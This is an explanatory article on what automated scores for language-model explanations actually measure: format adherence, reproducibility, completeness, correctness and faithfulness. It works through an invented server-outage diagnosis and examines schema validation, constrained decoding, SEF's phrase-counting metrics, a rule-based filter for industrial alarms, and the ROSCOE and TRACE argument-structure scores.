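# What explanation scores for language models measure: structure, reproducibility and correctness

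## What an explanation score can be about

A language model is a program that generates text, and people who rely on its answers often ask it to explain them. Reading every explanation takes too long, so researchers and companies score explanations automatically. An explanation score is a number that a rule, a program, another model or a person gives to a model's explanation. These scores have names like "transparency", "structure", "consistency" and "completeness", but scores with the same name can measure different things. One completeness score may count the sections that a model has filled in, while another compares the explanation with a record of what happened, so an explanation that omits most of what happened can still score high on the first.

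### Three kinds of text

A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats it as a separate form of explanation from free-text rationales because the steps come before the prediction. Each piece of text a model generates depends on the earlier ones, so a chain of thought at least has a chance to affect the answer.

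A justification comes after the answer. The simplest way to get one is to add "Explain your answer" to the request, a method that *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) lists separately from chain of thought. *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends putting the answer first in law, medicine and finance, as legal writing and military briefings do. It also draws on legal theory to distinguish how someone arrives at an answer from how they defend it. A judge may reach a verdict partly by hunch and still write a sound opinion. Similarly, a model's justification can be a good argument even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

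A structured record is a set of named fields that the model must fill in. *Root Cause Analysis Method Based on Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses failures in large online services. Its last step turns the model's output into JSON, a text format made of labelled fields, with one field each for the faulty component, a description of the failure and the reasoning path. Records like this overlap with the other kinds of text, because the reasoning field may in effect be a chain of thought if it comes before the field that names the cause, or a justification if it comes after.

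### An invented outage

The following example is invented. One afternoon at 14:20 the checkout page of an online shop stops working. The engineers give a language model their logs and ask for a diagnosis in a required format with four fields. The model returns this record:

- Cause: release 41 of the checkout software, which went live at 14:00.
- Mechanism: release 41 exhausts the servers' memory, the servers restart, and customers' requests time out.
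- Evidence: the deployment log shows release 41 at 14:00; the system log shows repeated restarts from 14:20; requests timed out over the same period.
- Confidence: 0.9.

The true cause was that the payment service's certificate expired at 14:20. A certificate is a file that a computer uses to prove its identity to other computers, which reject it after a set date. The checkout servers could no longer connect to the payment service, so requests waited until they timed out. An automatic health check found the checkout servers unresponsive and kept restarting them. Memory use stayed normal all afternoon, and Release 41 had changed the wording of a help page.

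### Six questions about one record

Someone who wants to know whether this is a good explanation could be asking any of six things.

| Question | Name of the property | What a checker needs | The outage record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the format right? | Schema adherence | The text and the required format | Passes |
| Would a second run give the same explanation? | Reproducibility | Explanations from repeated runs | Can pass |
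| Is the causal account complete? | Completeness | The text and a standard of what it must contain | Passes relative to the required format |
| Is the answer right? | Accuracy, when averaged over many cases | The answer and a reference | Fails |
| Is the reasoning correct? | Correct reasoning | A check of every premise and step | Fails |
| Did the stated reasons drive the answer? | Faithfulness | Evidence about the model itself | Unknown |

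A program can check that there are four fields and that the confidence is a number between 0 and 1 without any information about servers. Reproducibility is no harder to achieve. If the deployment log is at the top of the model's input and the model tends to choose the most recent change, ten runs could all give release 41. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which an explanation that picks out the same concept for every input may be perfectly consistent but is unlikely to be correct.

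An explanation is complete only relative to some standard, such as a required format or the actual events. The record meets the required format of cause, mechanism and evidence, and it connects the release to the failed requests without a gap, but it omits the certificate, the broken connection and the health check, which were part of the actual events. Readers can't tell from the wording that anything is missing.

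Showing that the answer is wrong requires a reference, an independent record of the right answer. Here, the reference is whatever the engineers eventually established. OpenRCA, a set of test cases for diagnosing failures, also uses a reference. According to *EviRCA* (2026), each case asks for some or all of three things (the time, the component and the reason), and an answer counts as correct only if every requested item matches the reference. This scoring does not assess the reasoning.

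Reasoning is correct when its premises are true and its steps support the conclusion. The reasoning in the outage record meets neither condition. The memory never ran out, and the evidence field contains nothing about memory. The listed evidence is true, but an expired certificate would produce the same restarts and timeouts, and a release twenty minutes before an outage is weak evidence that the release caused it.

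In this example the answer and the reasoning are both wrong, but an answer can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. If release 41 had contained a wrong network address for the payment service, the record would name the right cause and still give a false mechanism. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this. It recorded 754 faults in two test applications, let models investigate them with diagnostic tools, and identified the observations needed to confirm each cause. GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis without having collected all of that evidence in 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on the other. These figures measure unsupported answers rather than false explanations, because the grading covered what the model looked at and not what it wrote about its reasoning.

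The opposite mismatch, a plausible causal account with a wrong diagnosis, also occurs. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available models on 48,000 simulated failures. It checked whether the route by which a failure supposedly spread was possible on a map of the system, and separately whether the model had correctly identified the fault's location and type. When Llama 3.3 worked from a plan on one of the two datasets, its top-ranked route was possible 72% of the time and its top-ranked diagnosis was right 23% of the time. Newer models would presumably diagnose better than these older ones, but however good the model is, a possible route shows only that a failure could have spread that way.

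The record alone cannot show whether the explanation is faithful. The model may have weighed the timing and the restarts and inferred a memory problem, in which case the explanation is faithful but wrong. Or the model may pick whichever change appears first in its input, in which case the passage about memory had no influence on the choice. The text would be identical either way. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model can faithfully explain its own incorrect answer, and that a convincing explanation can hide what influenced the answer. Tests of faithfulness therefore have to go beyond the text, for instance by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes.

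### Whether the score itself can be trusted

All six questions are about explanations, but two more are about the score itself. Social scientists have established terms for these two, because they often measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, quote short versions of both questions, "can it be repeated?" for reliability and "is it right?" for validity.

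Their simplest example is height. Each reading with a ruler equals the true height plus an error:

reading = true height + error

If errors in measuring height scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. On dating profiles, people overstate their height, men more often and by more than women, and averaging a thousand profiles doesn't remove the overstatement. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) treats random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity.

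A score has measurement validity if it measures the property it is named after. The technical literature mostly calls this "construct validity", and "valid" alone could be confused with the term for arguments in logic. Suppose a program gives the outage record a transparency score of 4 out of 4, one point for each filled field. It will give the same record 4 again tomorrow, so the score is perfectly reliable. But it would also give 4 to a record with an obviously wrong cause, so its reliability doesn't show that it measures transparency. Reliability of the score is also different from reproducibility of the explanation. This program always gives the same text the same score, even if the model writes a different explanation on every run. A model judge, a language model that grades another model's output, may give the same text two different scores.

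How to repair a measure depends on whether it lacks reliability or measurement validity. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) is about measures of social bias in language software, but its advice also applies to explanation scores. It suggests that when a measure is merely unreliable, the thinking behind it may be sound and only the indicators need replacing. When a measure lacks measurement validity, it may be measuring something else, and might even be useful for that. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that an unreliable score also limits how much measurement validity anyone can demonstrate.

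Measurement validity comes in degrees, and people have to argue for it from several kinds of evidence. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists some of them: whether the score covers the whole property or just the part that is easy to measure, whether it rises and falls with some outside criterion, and whether it agrees with measures of related things and stays independent of unrelated ones. On coverage, Wang and colleagues object to scoring diagnosis by final answers alone, because diagnostic ability includes investigating the failure. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) applied the outside-criterion test to automated scores for counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to differ for the result to change. The scores correlated only weakly with people's ratings of quality, the correlations varied by dataset, and combining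 several scores did not reliably help. These results count heavily against using the scores as a substitute for human ratings, but they do not show that the scores measure nothing.

A score's name can mislead even when the scoring rule is public. Qian and colleagues use six scores and group three of them under "faithfulness". These three reward specialist terms, phrases such as "based on", and specifics such as numbers and quotations. These features of the text are not evidence of what drove the model's answer. In discussing limitations, Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a response can score well while containing factual errors.

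### Plausible and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the usual source for the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg took the terms from earlier writers and argued that the field kept mixing them up. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation shows how the model reasoned. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with an obviously bad one.

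Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human ratings of explanations measure plausibility and should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, since if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of the input as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing and so would do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided.

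Plausibility is also separate from being right. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as being convincing whether or not the model was correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful. The six questions therefore leave it out, and rating the outage record as highly plausible answers none of them. Plausibility also depends on the reader. Software releases do cause outages, so most engineers would probably accept the record, but the one who had the certificate's renewal date in a calendar would not. *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs* (Mahon, Ford and Hackett, 2026) goes further and includes the listener's prior beliefs in its definition of a good explanation.

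One remedy is to give each grader only what its question requires. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) uses three model judges. One rates writing quality from the explanation alone, another checks the explanation's claims against the source text, and a third tries to answer a question using the explanation. A well-written but unsupported explanation then gets a high mark for writing and a low one for support, a difference that a single overall grade would hide.

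### How many metrics there are

Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed explanation metrics that need no human participants. They found 362 publications that had proposed such a metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. They also named seven desirable properties. An explanation should be concise, match human expectations, be available for every output, reflect the model's true reasoning, stay similar for similar inputs, stay the same on repetition, and be quick to compute. Eighteen of the 41 groups directly target whether an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning, which they call fidelity, and only two target whether it stays the same on repetition.

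Little of this work was designed for written explanations. The reviewers found only two groups of metrics that had been used on natural-language explanations, though they think another fifteen could be adapted. The most popular group, with 119 references, compares explanations with a known right answer. The reviewers warn that when this answer is a human's account of the reasons, the comparison tends to measure plausibility rather than fidelity. Few of the metrics have a threshold for a good score. The reviewers deliberately exclude the underlying model's accuracy because it is a property of the model, not the explanation, so an explanation could meet all seven criteria and still accompany a wrong answer.

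## Schema adherence: checking fields, sections and phrases

Schema adherence is the easiest property of an explanation to check, because a program needs only the text and the required format. A validator program compares labelled fields with a written specification, and a pattern matcher searches ordinary prose for particular words or headings.

### What a validator checks

The usual way to specify a JSON format is a JSON Schema, a document that lists the fields and the rules for each. A schema for the outage record could look like this:

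```
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["cause", "mechanism", "evidence", "confidence"],
  "properties": {
    "cause":      {"type": "string", "minLength": 1},
    "mechanism":  {"type": "string", "minLength": 1},
    "evidence":   {"type": "string", "minLength": 1},
    "confidence": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 1}
  }
}
```

The first three fields must contain some text, and the confidence must be a number from 0 to 1. *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2020) defines these rules and several others, such as "enum", which restricts a field to a list of allowed values, and "pattern", which requires the text to match a template such as four digits, a hyphen and two digits. The validator applies each rule to its own part of the record. It checks the mechanism field without comparing it to the evidence field, so it can't detect that the evidence never mentions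 memory.

The outage record passes, and it would also pass if the cause were "expired certificate" or an unrelated word. An "enum" rule listing the shop's services and recent releases would reject the unrelated word but still allow release 41. A stricter schema helps only where its author can rule out wrong answers in advance.

*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) gives the example of an invoice dated February 12, 2024, for $1,530.00. The extracted record has the date 2024-02-31 and the amount 1530.50. Both values pass a check that only requires text. A strict date check would catch February 31, but no format rule would catch the extra fifty cents. Wright and colleagues specify that validators leave such date checks off by default.

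### How a decoder forces adherence

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the format before the software picks. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes the procedure. The software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which symbols may follow which. After every token it works out which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all others to zero. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the formula for the new probabilities:

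new probability of an allowed token = old probability / Z

Z is the sum of the old probabilities of all allowed tokens. Suppose the model's first token is an opening brace with probability 0.6 and "Sure" with probability 0.4. Only the brace is allowed, so Z is 0.6 and the brace's new probability is 1. Inside the cause field, however, any text is allowed, so the model's own probabilities determine whether it writes "release 41" or "expired certificate".

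A perfect adherence score may therefore reflect the decoder rather than the model's reasoning. On OpenAI's own test of complicated schemas, a model trained to follow them reached 93%, and adding constrained decoding raised this to 100%. Imperfect scores can also come from the software. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) calls constrained decoding the dominant way to enforce structured output. It tested six implementations on 10,000 real schemas and found gaps in what they could handle. OpenAI also lists cases where the output can still fail to match the schema, such as when the model refuses a request or reaches its length limit mid-record.

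Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, measured the gap between valid formatting and correct content. Four models converted 300 invented restaurant orders into JSON, once with the format only described in the prompt and once using the provider's schema mode. An order counted as correct only if every item, size, change and dietary restriction matched the reference.

| Model | Valid, prompt only | Valid, schema mode | Correct, prompt only | Correct, schema mode |
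|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 31.3% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.7% | 100.0% | 31.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.7% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

With schema mode on, all four models have the same adherence score, but their share of correct orders ranges from 2.0% to 81.3%. In one case, a customer who had ruled out dairy asked for cheese sauce on fries, and Qwen3 returned a valid record that accepted the order. The menu was small and the marking was strict, so the percentages don't predict how a real restaurant's system would do.

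Leading commercial models also follow the schema more reliably than they fill in correct values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from text, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4 met the schema in 99.3% of cases but got 79.8% of the values right. Part of this gap comes from exact matching, which marks "United States" wrong when the reference answer is "American". The company behind the benchmark included its own model, which ranked sixth.

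Small error rates add up when a record has many fields. In a test by Goh and Mueller, who work for a company that develops error-detection software, GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right when extracting personal data, but only 46% of its records were right in every field. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. But in most of these tasks the model only has to find values that are already in the input, whereas explaining an outage often means naming a cause that doesn't appear in any log.

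### Whether the constraint changes the answer

When the decoder forces the format, adherence is uninformative, and the forcing may also make answers worse. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found signs of this in small models that can run on a phone or laptop. When the prompt only described the format, 61.5% of outputs were valid and 19.7% contained the right answer. Forcing the format made every output valid, but right answers fell to 11.0%, and outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. The practical loss was smaller because many of the right answers in the first condition were in unusable JSON. Outputs that were both right and usable fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%.

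The loss was much larger in a second test, in which a model filled in calendar entries. All outputs were valid in both conditions, but correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when Ray forced the format. In one case, the model entered a requested 30-minute meeting as 180 minutes.

Nguyen and colleagues disagree that the constraint itself does the damage. They prove that if the prompt, the expected format and the preceding reasoning stay the same, and the format permits the right answer, then:

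new probability of the right answer = old probability / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₜ)

Each token of the answer has its own Z, which is at most 1, so the probability of the right answer can't fall. Experiments with models of up to 32 billion parameters fit the proof. Reasoning inside JSON often did worse than reasoning in free text, but when the prompt and format were the same, adding the constraint generally maintained or improved accuracy. The paper attributes the earlier losses to differences in prompts and formats.

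The proof makes it doubtful that excluding invalid outputs caused the accuracy loss in the calendar result. The outputs were already valid without the constraint, so a decoder that allowed every valid output would have had almost nothing to remove. Ray's comparison keeps the model and the requests fixed but doesn't require identical prompts. The loss may therefore have come from different instructions, or from a decoder that was stricter than the validator about spacing or field order. This is an inference that Ray doesn't test. Whatever the cause, the adherence score was 100% in both conditions while accuracy nearly halved.

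A constraint can also put particular words into an explanation. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin every response with "Let's think step by step". This usually raised accuracy on mathematics problems, but it lowered one model's accuracy on competition problems by 6.6 points.

### The six metrics of SEF

Some explanation scores count phrases. The Structured Explainability Framework (SEF) of Qian and colleagues has a prompt for generating structured explanations and six metrics for scoring them. Each metric takes the explanation and the model's yes-or-no prediction and returns a number between 0 and 1.

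| Metric | Score of 1.0 | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first/last | The answer appears in both the first and the last 200 characters | 0.5 for one of the two, 0 for neither |
| Answer clarity | An explicit statement such as "Final answer: No" | 0.7 for wording such as "therefore, Yes"; 0.3 if the answer appears anywhere; otherwise 0 |
| Conclusion isolation | A heading such as "Conclusion:" | 0.6 for "in conclusion", "therefore" and similar; otherwise 0 |
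| Domain terminology consistency | At least 5 terms from a specialist word list | 0.8 for at least 3, 0.5 for at least 1, otherwise 0.2; 0.5 if there is no list |
| Conclusion–evidence alignment | At least 3 linking phrases such as "based on", and at least 1 sign of analysis | 0.8 for 2 linking phrases, 0.5 for 1, 0.3 for signs of analysis alone, otherwise 0 |
| Fact specificity | At least 4 specifics (numbers, quotations, "first", "second") and at most 1 vague word | 0.8 for at least 3 specifics, 0.6 for 2, 0.4 for 1, otherwise 0.2 |

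Qian and colleagues classify the first three as plausibility and the last three as faithfulness, even though domain terminology consistency and conclusion–evidence alignment only count words and phrases. No rule checks whether the evidence after "based on" exists. Scores of argument structure assess whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

In an explanation shorter than 200 characters, the first and last 200 characters are the same text, so a bare "Yes" gets full marks for putting the answer both first and last. The published rule also mentions matching the answer as a plain string of letters. If the program does this for yes/no answers, it will find "no" inside "not" and "diagnosis".

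### A wrong answer with full marks

Suppose the question is whether release 41 caused the checkout outage. The right answer is no. The following invented explanation uses the headings from SEF's prompt:

> ANSWER PREVIEW: Yes.
>
> KEY FACTS: First, the deployment log shows release 41 at 14:00. Second, the system log shows repeated server restarts from 14:20.
>
> ANALYSIS: Based on the deployment log, release 41 was the last change before the outage. According to the system log, the servers kept restarting. Based on this timing, release 41 exhausted their memory, and requests timed out.
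>
> CONCLUSION: Release 41 caused the outage. My answer is: Yes.

A second explanation is short and correct:

> No. The certificate of the payment service had expired, and the checkout servers could not connect to it.

SEF's word lists cover law, medicine and finance, so the scores below assume a software list containing "deployment", "log", "server", "memory" and "certificate".

| Metric | Wrong explanation | Correct explanation |
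|---|---|---|
| Answer first/last | 1.0: "Yes" near the start and the end | 1.0: the text is under 200 characters |
| Answer clarity | 1.0: "My answer is: Yes" | 0.3: "No" appears, without a set phrase |
| Conclusion isolation | 1.0: the heading "CONCLUSION:" | 0 |
| Domain terminology consistency | 1.0: more than five listed terms | 0.5: two listed terms |
| Conclusion–evidence alignment | 1.0: three linking phrases and the heading "ANALYSIS" | 0 |
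| Fact specificity | 1.0: release number, times, "first", "second" | 0.2: no specifics |

The wrong explanation simply followed SEF's prompt, which asks for these headings, specific facts, specialist terms and a last line beginning "My answer is:". A model that does this will get high scores on most of the metrics whatever it concludes.

### SEF's correlations and accuracy

Qian and colleagues tested four openly available models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on 1,618 yes/no questions about consumer contracts, the legal rule on hearsay, medical research and financial news. Each model answered with seven prompting methods, including SEF, chain of thought and a direct answer without explanation. They then compared the metrics with whether each answer was right, over a reported 90,608 outputs.

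All six metrics correlated with correctness, with correlations ranging from 0.20 for domain terminology to 0.42 for answer clarity. Squaring these values shows that each metric accounts for about 4 to 18% of the variance in correctness. Qian and colleagues also report that every correlation is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but even a correlation of 0.011 would be if the 90,608 reported outputs were independent. They aren't, as the paper acknowledges, because the same questions and models recur. The paper also doesn't explain why it reports 90,608 outputs when four models, seven methods and 1,618 questions give exactly half that number, 45,304.

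Even a small share of unreadable answers could produce part of the correlation. Suppose, hypothetically, that 4% of outputs contain no recognisable yes or no, and that they score 0 for clarity and count as errors. The others all score 1, and 85% of them are right. The correlation between clarity and correctness would then be about 0.43, slightly above the highest that Qian and colleagues report, even though clarity would not help tell right from wrong among the readable answers.

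The SEF prompt had an average accuracy of 83.9%, against 78.6% for chain of thought and 80.9% for direct answers. These averages give each of the four subjects equal weight, although hearsay had 94 questions and medicine 1,000. On hearsay, SEF scored 54.5%, not much better than chance. The comparison is evidence that the prompt helps these models answer questions, but not that a reader can use the metrics to tell which of two SEF explanations is right.

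### An ablation that falls below chance

Qian and colleagues removed parts of the prompt and reran the test to find out which ones mattered (a procedure called ablation). Removing the instructions tied to all three faithfulness metrics lowered average accuracy by 4.3 points. Removing those tied to all three plausibility metrics lowered it by 32.9 points, to 51.0%. They conclude that explicit structure contributes most to performance.

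On the financial questions, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 35.1%. Losing the ability to structure an explanation shouldn't make a model less accurate than guessing yes or no at random, which would be right about 50% of the time. With 128 questions and four models, 35.1% is too far below 50% to be due to chance.

More likely, many outputs no longer contained an answer that the scoring program could read, and the program counted them as errors. The removed instructions told the model to state yes or no at the start and to end with "My answer is:". If the readable answers had stayed as accurate as before, about 63% of the outputs would have had to be unreadable to produce this result. Ray documents a similar effect on two-step arithmetic, where 32.2% of prompted outputs contained the right answer but only 3.3% had it in a usable format.

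This remains an inference. Qian and colleagues don't report how the program extracted answers or what it did when it found none. They also don't give the share of yes and no answers in the reference, so a program or model that defaulted to the less common answer could also have scored 35.1%. Their code is public, and rerunning the ablation with unreadable answers counted separately would settle the question. If the inference is right, much of the 32.9-point drop measures whether a program could find the answer, and the ablation provides little evidence about whether structure improves reasoning.

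### SEF as a first filter

Qian and colleagues describe the metrics as a first-pass filter that measures compliance with a structure, and leave assessing meaning to human experts in future work. The rules take little compute, need no second model and always give the same text the same score. A clear layout can also help a reviewer find the mistake in a wrong answer. But Qian and colleagues warn that structure may make wrong answers more convincing, and that their results cover only yes/no questions and models of one size.

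Using SEF as a filter is reasonable for outputs with missing answers or sections, since a reviewer would have to send those back anyway. SEF is untested as a filter for wrong answers. Qian and colleagues don't propose a cut-off score or report how many errors one would catch. SEF would also filter out little if every explanation came from its own prompt, because nearly all of them would have the features it checks for.

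### Rules that compare an explanation with its input

A study with stricter rules had a similar result. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) describes a monitoring system for industrial equipment such as tanks and heated vessels. When a reading differs from what is expected, conventional detectors classify the cause as a change in the process, a faulty instrument or data corrupted on the way, or leave it undetermined. A language model running on a local computer then generates an explanation of the decision for the operator.

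An explanation reaches the operator only if it passes six rules. It must:

- have the required JSON format;
- name the cause that the detectors chose;
- contain only numbers that occur in the facts given to the model;
- recommend a check that belongs to that cause;
- assert no other cause;
- be no longer than 80 words.

If it fails, the operator sees a prewritten template instead. The number rule allows rounding. A number x with d decimal places passes if some number a in the facts satisfies

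|x − a| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

so a measurement of 4.23 permits "4.2" but not "4.3". SEF, by contrast, rewards any number, including an invented one.

Klymenko generated 1,300 explanations of 260 simulated incidents, using four models, one of them through two software frameworks. The rules accepted 1,296 explanations and rejected four, all of which lacked a closing brace. The detectors had chosen the wrong cause in 26 of the incidents. Every accepted explanation of those incidents repeated the wrong cause, and the rules would have rejected an explanation that named the true one.

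That design is a sensible way to keep the model from overruling the detectors, because the detectors were right in 90% of incidents, while the models were right in 47 to 59% when given the same evidence and asked to decide for themselves. But the design also means that the 99.7% pass rate measures agreement with the detectors, not whether the detectors were right.

The rules also let through mistakes that had nothing to do with the detectors. Klymenko read 50 accepted explanations and judged 46 faithful to the decision and its evidence. Here, "faithful" means that an explanation matched the model's input, not that it revealed what drove the model's output. Three of the other four described growing noise as a steady bias in the instrument. Two explanations said a value had been stuck for 40 seconds, which was actually the time between the first alarm and the decision. The rules accepted this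 error because the number appeared in the facts. Klymenko was the only rater and had also built the system, so someone else needs to confirm the count of 46.

Some accepted explanations had almost no content. Only 14% of those from the smallest model quoted a measurement from the evidence, compared with 65% from the largest. Klymenko read ten from the smallest model, and eight of them just restated the definition of the cause. Klymenko suggests adding a rule that checks the mechanism as well as the cause, but it would work only where the evidence includes a mechanism. The outage record doesn't include one, so the rule could not check the claim about memory.

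## Argument structure: scoring how claims and evidence are arranged

An explanation can have every required field and still contain no argument, for example if it names a cause and then lists unrelated facts. Scores of argument structure are meant to detect this by classifying what each sentence contributes, such as evidence or a conclusion, and checking how the sentences follow one another. SEF's metrics, in contrast, mostly search for set phrases and headings.

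### Toulmin's model of argument

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin published an influential model of argument in 1958. It has six parts, illustrated here with an argument for the wrong diagnosis in the outage example:

| Part | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | Release 41 caused the outage |
| Data | The facts offered in support | Release 41 went live at 14:00, and checkout failed at 14:20 |
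| Warrant | The reason why the data support the claim | A failure soon after a release usually comes from the release |
| Backing | Support for the warrant | Most of the shop's past outages followed a release |
| Qualifier | The strength of the claim | Probably |
| Rebuttal | Circumstances in which the claim would fail | Unless something else changed at the same time |

Bex and Prakken explain in *Toulmin Argumentation Logic* that the warrant turns the data into a reason for the claim. If the qualifier leaves room for exceptions, an exception can defeat the claim. The expired certificate is such an exception, but no exceptions are considered in the outage record.

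Toulmin also held that good reasoning depends on the field, and *Odyssey* (2026) adopts this view in its system for representing arguments. For example, judging whether a failure soon after a release usually comes from the release takes knowledge of software. Recognising that the sentence is a warrant takes much less, so a program can identify the warrant without being able to judge whether it is true.

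### Earlier scores that need no reference

The obvious way to grade reasoning is to compare it with a correct solution, but for most questions nobody has written one. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, introduced 18 metrics, most of which need only the problem and the model's reasoning. Many of them turn each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors. The alignment of a reasoning step h with the problem text is

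alignment(h) = ½ × (1 + max cos(h, s))

where cos(h, s) is the similarity between the step and a sentence s of the problem, and "max" selects the most similar sentence. The average over all steps is a score that Golovneva and colleagues call "faithfulness", although it measures only closeness to the problem text. Other ROSCOE metrics use a classifier that estimates the probability that two sentences contradict each other. Such a metric could catch the outage record's false claim about memory only if the shop's logs included memory readings.

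On several sets of examples with deliberately inserted errors, the best ROSCOE metrics separated damaged from intact reasoning almost perfectly, but they agreed only moderately with experts who marked errors in real model outputs. Thresholds also didn't carry over between datasets. One that detected repetition in one dataset would have flagged almost every explanation in another, including the intact ones.

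*ReCEval* (2023) scores each step for correctness (whether it follows from the information so far) and informativeness (whether it adds something useful towards the answer). In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) sort the criteria behind such metrics into four groups: whether a step agrees with the given information, whether it is free of errors, whether earlier steps supply what it needs, and whether it helps to reach the right answer. In their example, "Next, we add 42 to 16" fails the third criterion when nothing before it explains the 42. All four criteria concern what the steps assert.

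### How TRACE computes a score

*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) instead considers only the type of each sentence. A program splits a chain of thought into sentences, and a small classifier processes each one separately, estimating a probability for each of eight labels. Six of the labels are Toulmin's. The other two, monitoring ("Wait, I need to be more careful") and evaluation ("which is correct"), come from the psychologist John Flavell's work on how people keep track of their own thinking. A sentence receives every label with a probability above 0.5, so it can have several labels or none.

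The first part of the score, state validity, measures how closely each sentence's labels match a list of allowed combinations:

V = (1/N) × Σ max J(Lᵢ, S)

N is the number of sentences, Lᵢ is the set of labels on sentence i, and S is an allowed set. J is the number of labels that Lᵢ and S share, divided by the number of different labels across both. "Max" takes the highest J across the allowed sets, which are claim, data, warrant, backing and evaluation on their own, plus five pairs such as data with warrant. A sentence labelled only "claim" scores 1. "Release 41 probably caused the outage" is a claim with a qualifier, so its best match is "claim" and it scores ½. A sentence scores 0 if it has no label, or if its only labels are qualifier, rebuttal or monitoring.

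Toulmin's model, by contrast, treats qualifiers and rebuttals as parts of an argument. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) follows the original model more closely. It uses GPT-4o to rate the logic of a recommendation from 1 to 5 and to check whether the response addresses constraints (its qualifier) and the main trade-offs (its rebuttal).

The second part of TRACE, transition coherence, looks at neighbouring sentences, skipping those without labels. It pairs every label of one sentence with every label of the next. Some pairs count as good, such as data followed by a claim, or monitoring followed by data. Others count as bad, such as monitoring followed by a qualifier, and the rest are neutral. The formula is

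C = ½ × ((good − bad) / total + 1)

where "total" includes the neutral pairs. The final score is a weighted sum:

TRACE = 0.7 × V + 0.3 × C

Kim and Yang give state validity the larger weight because they think the order of sentences matters only once the sentences are well formed. Both parts and their weighted sum lie between 0 and 1. An engineer can look up which sentences lost points. Scoring one chain of thought takes about ten seconds on an ordinary processor.

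The score's accuracy depends on how accurately the classifier labels sentences. Kim and Yang trained the classifier on about 100,000 sentences labelled by larger language models, then tested it against three researchers' labels for 400 sentences. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of the classifier's labels that match the researchers' with the share of the researchers' labels that it finds. The average over the eight labels is 0.666, where 1 is perfect. The classifier does best on qualifiers (0.821), because words like "probably" make them easy to identify. It does worst on warrants (0.547), which connect the evidence to the conclusion.

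The researchers also disagreed with one another. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.672, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and Yang conclude that the classifier is near the limit set by human disagreement, but the closeness of its F1 score (0.666) to the kappa doesn't establish this, because the two are different scales.

### The score of a five-sentence argument

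The following invented argument gives the right diagnosis of the outage. The labels follow the published definitions, though the classifier might choose others.

| Sentence | Labels | State validity |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The payment service's certificate expired at 14:20. | Data | 1 |
| 2. Without a valid certificate, checkout could not connect to that service, so requests timed out. | Warrant | 1 |
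| 3. The expired certificate probably caused the outage. | Claim, qualifier | 0.5 |
| 4. Wait, I should check that. | Monitoring | 0 |
| 5. The logs show failed connections to that service from 14:20. | Data | 1 |

State validity is 3.5 / 5 = 0.70. There are six label pairs:

- data → warrant: good
- warrant → claim: good
- warrant → qualifier: neutral
- claim → monitoring: neutral
- qualifier → monitoring: bad
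- monitoring → data: good

Transition coherence is ½ × ((3 − 1) / 6 + 1) = 0.67, and the score is 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.69.

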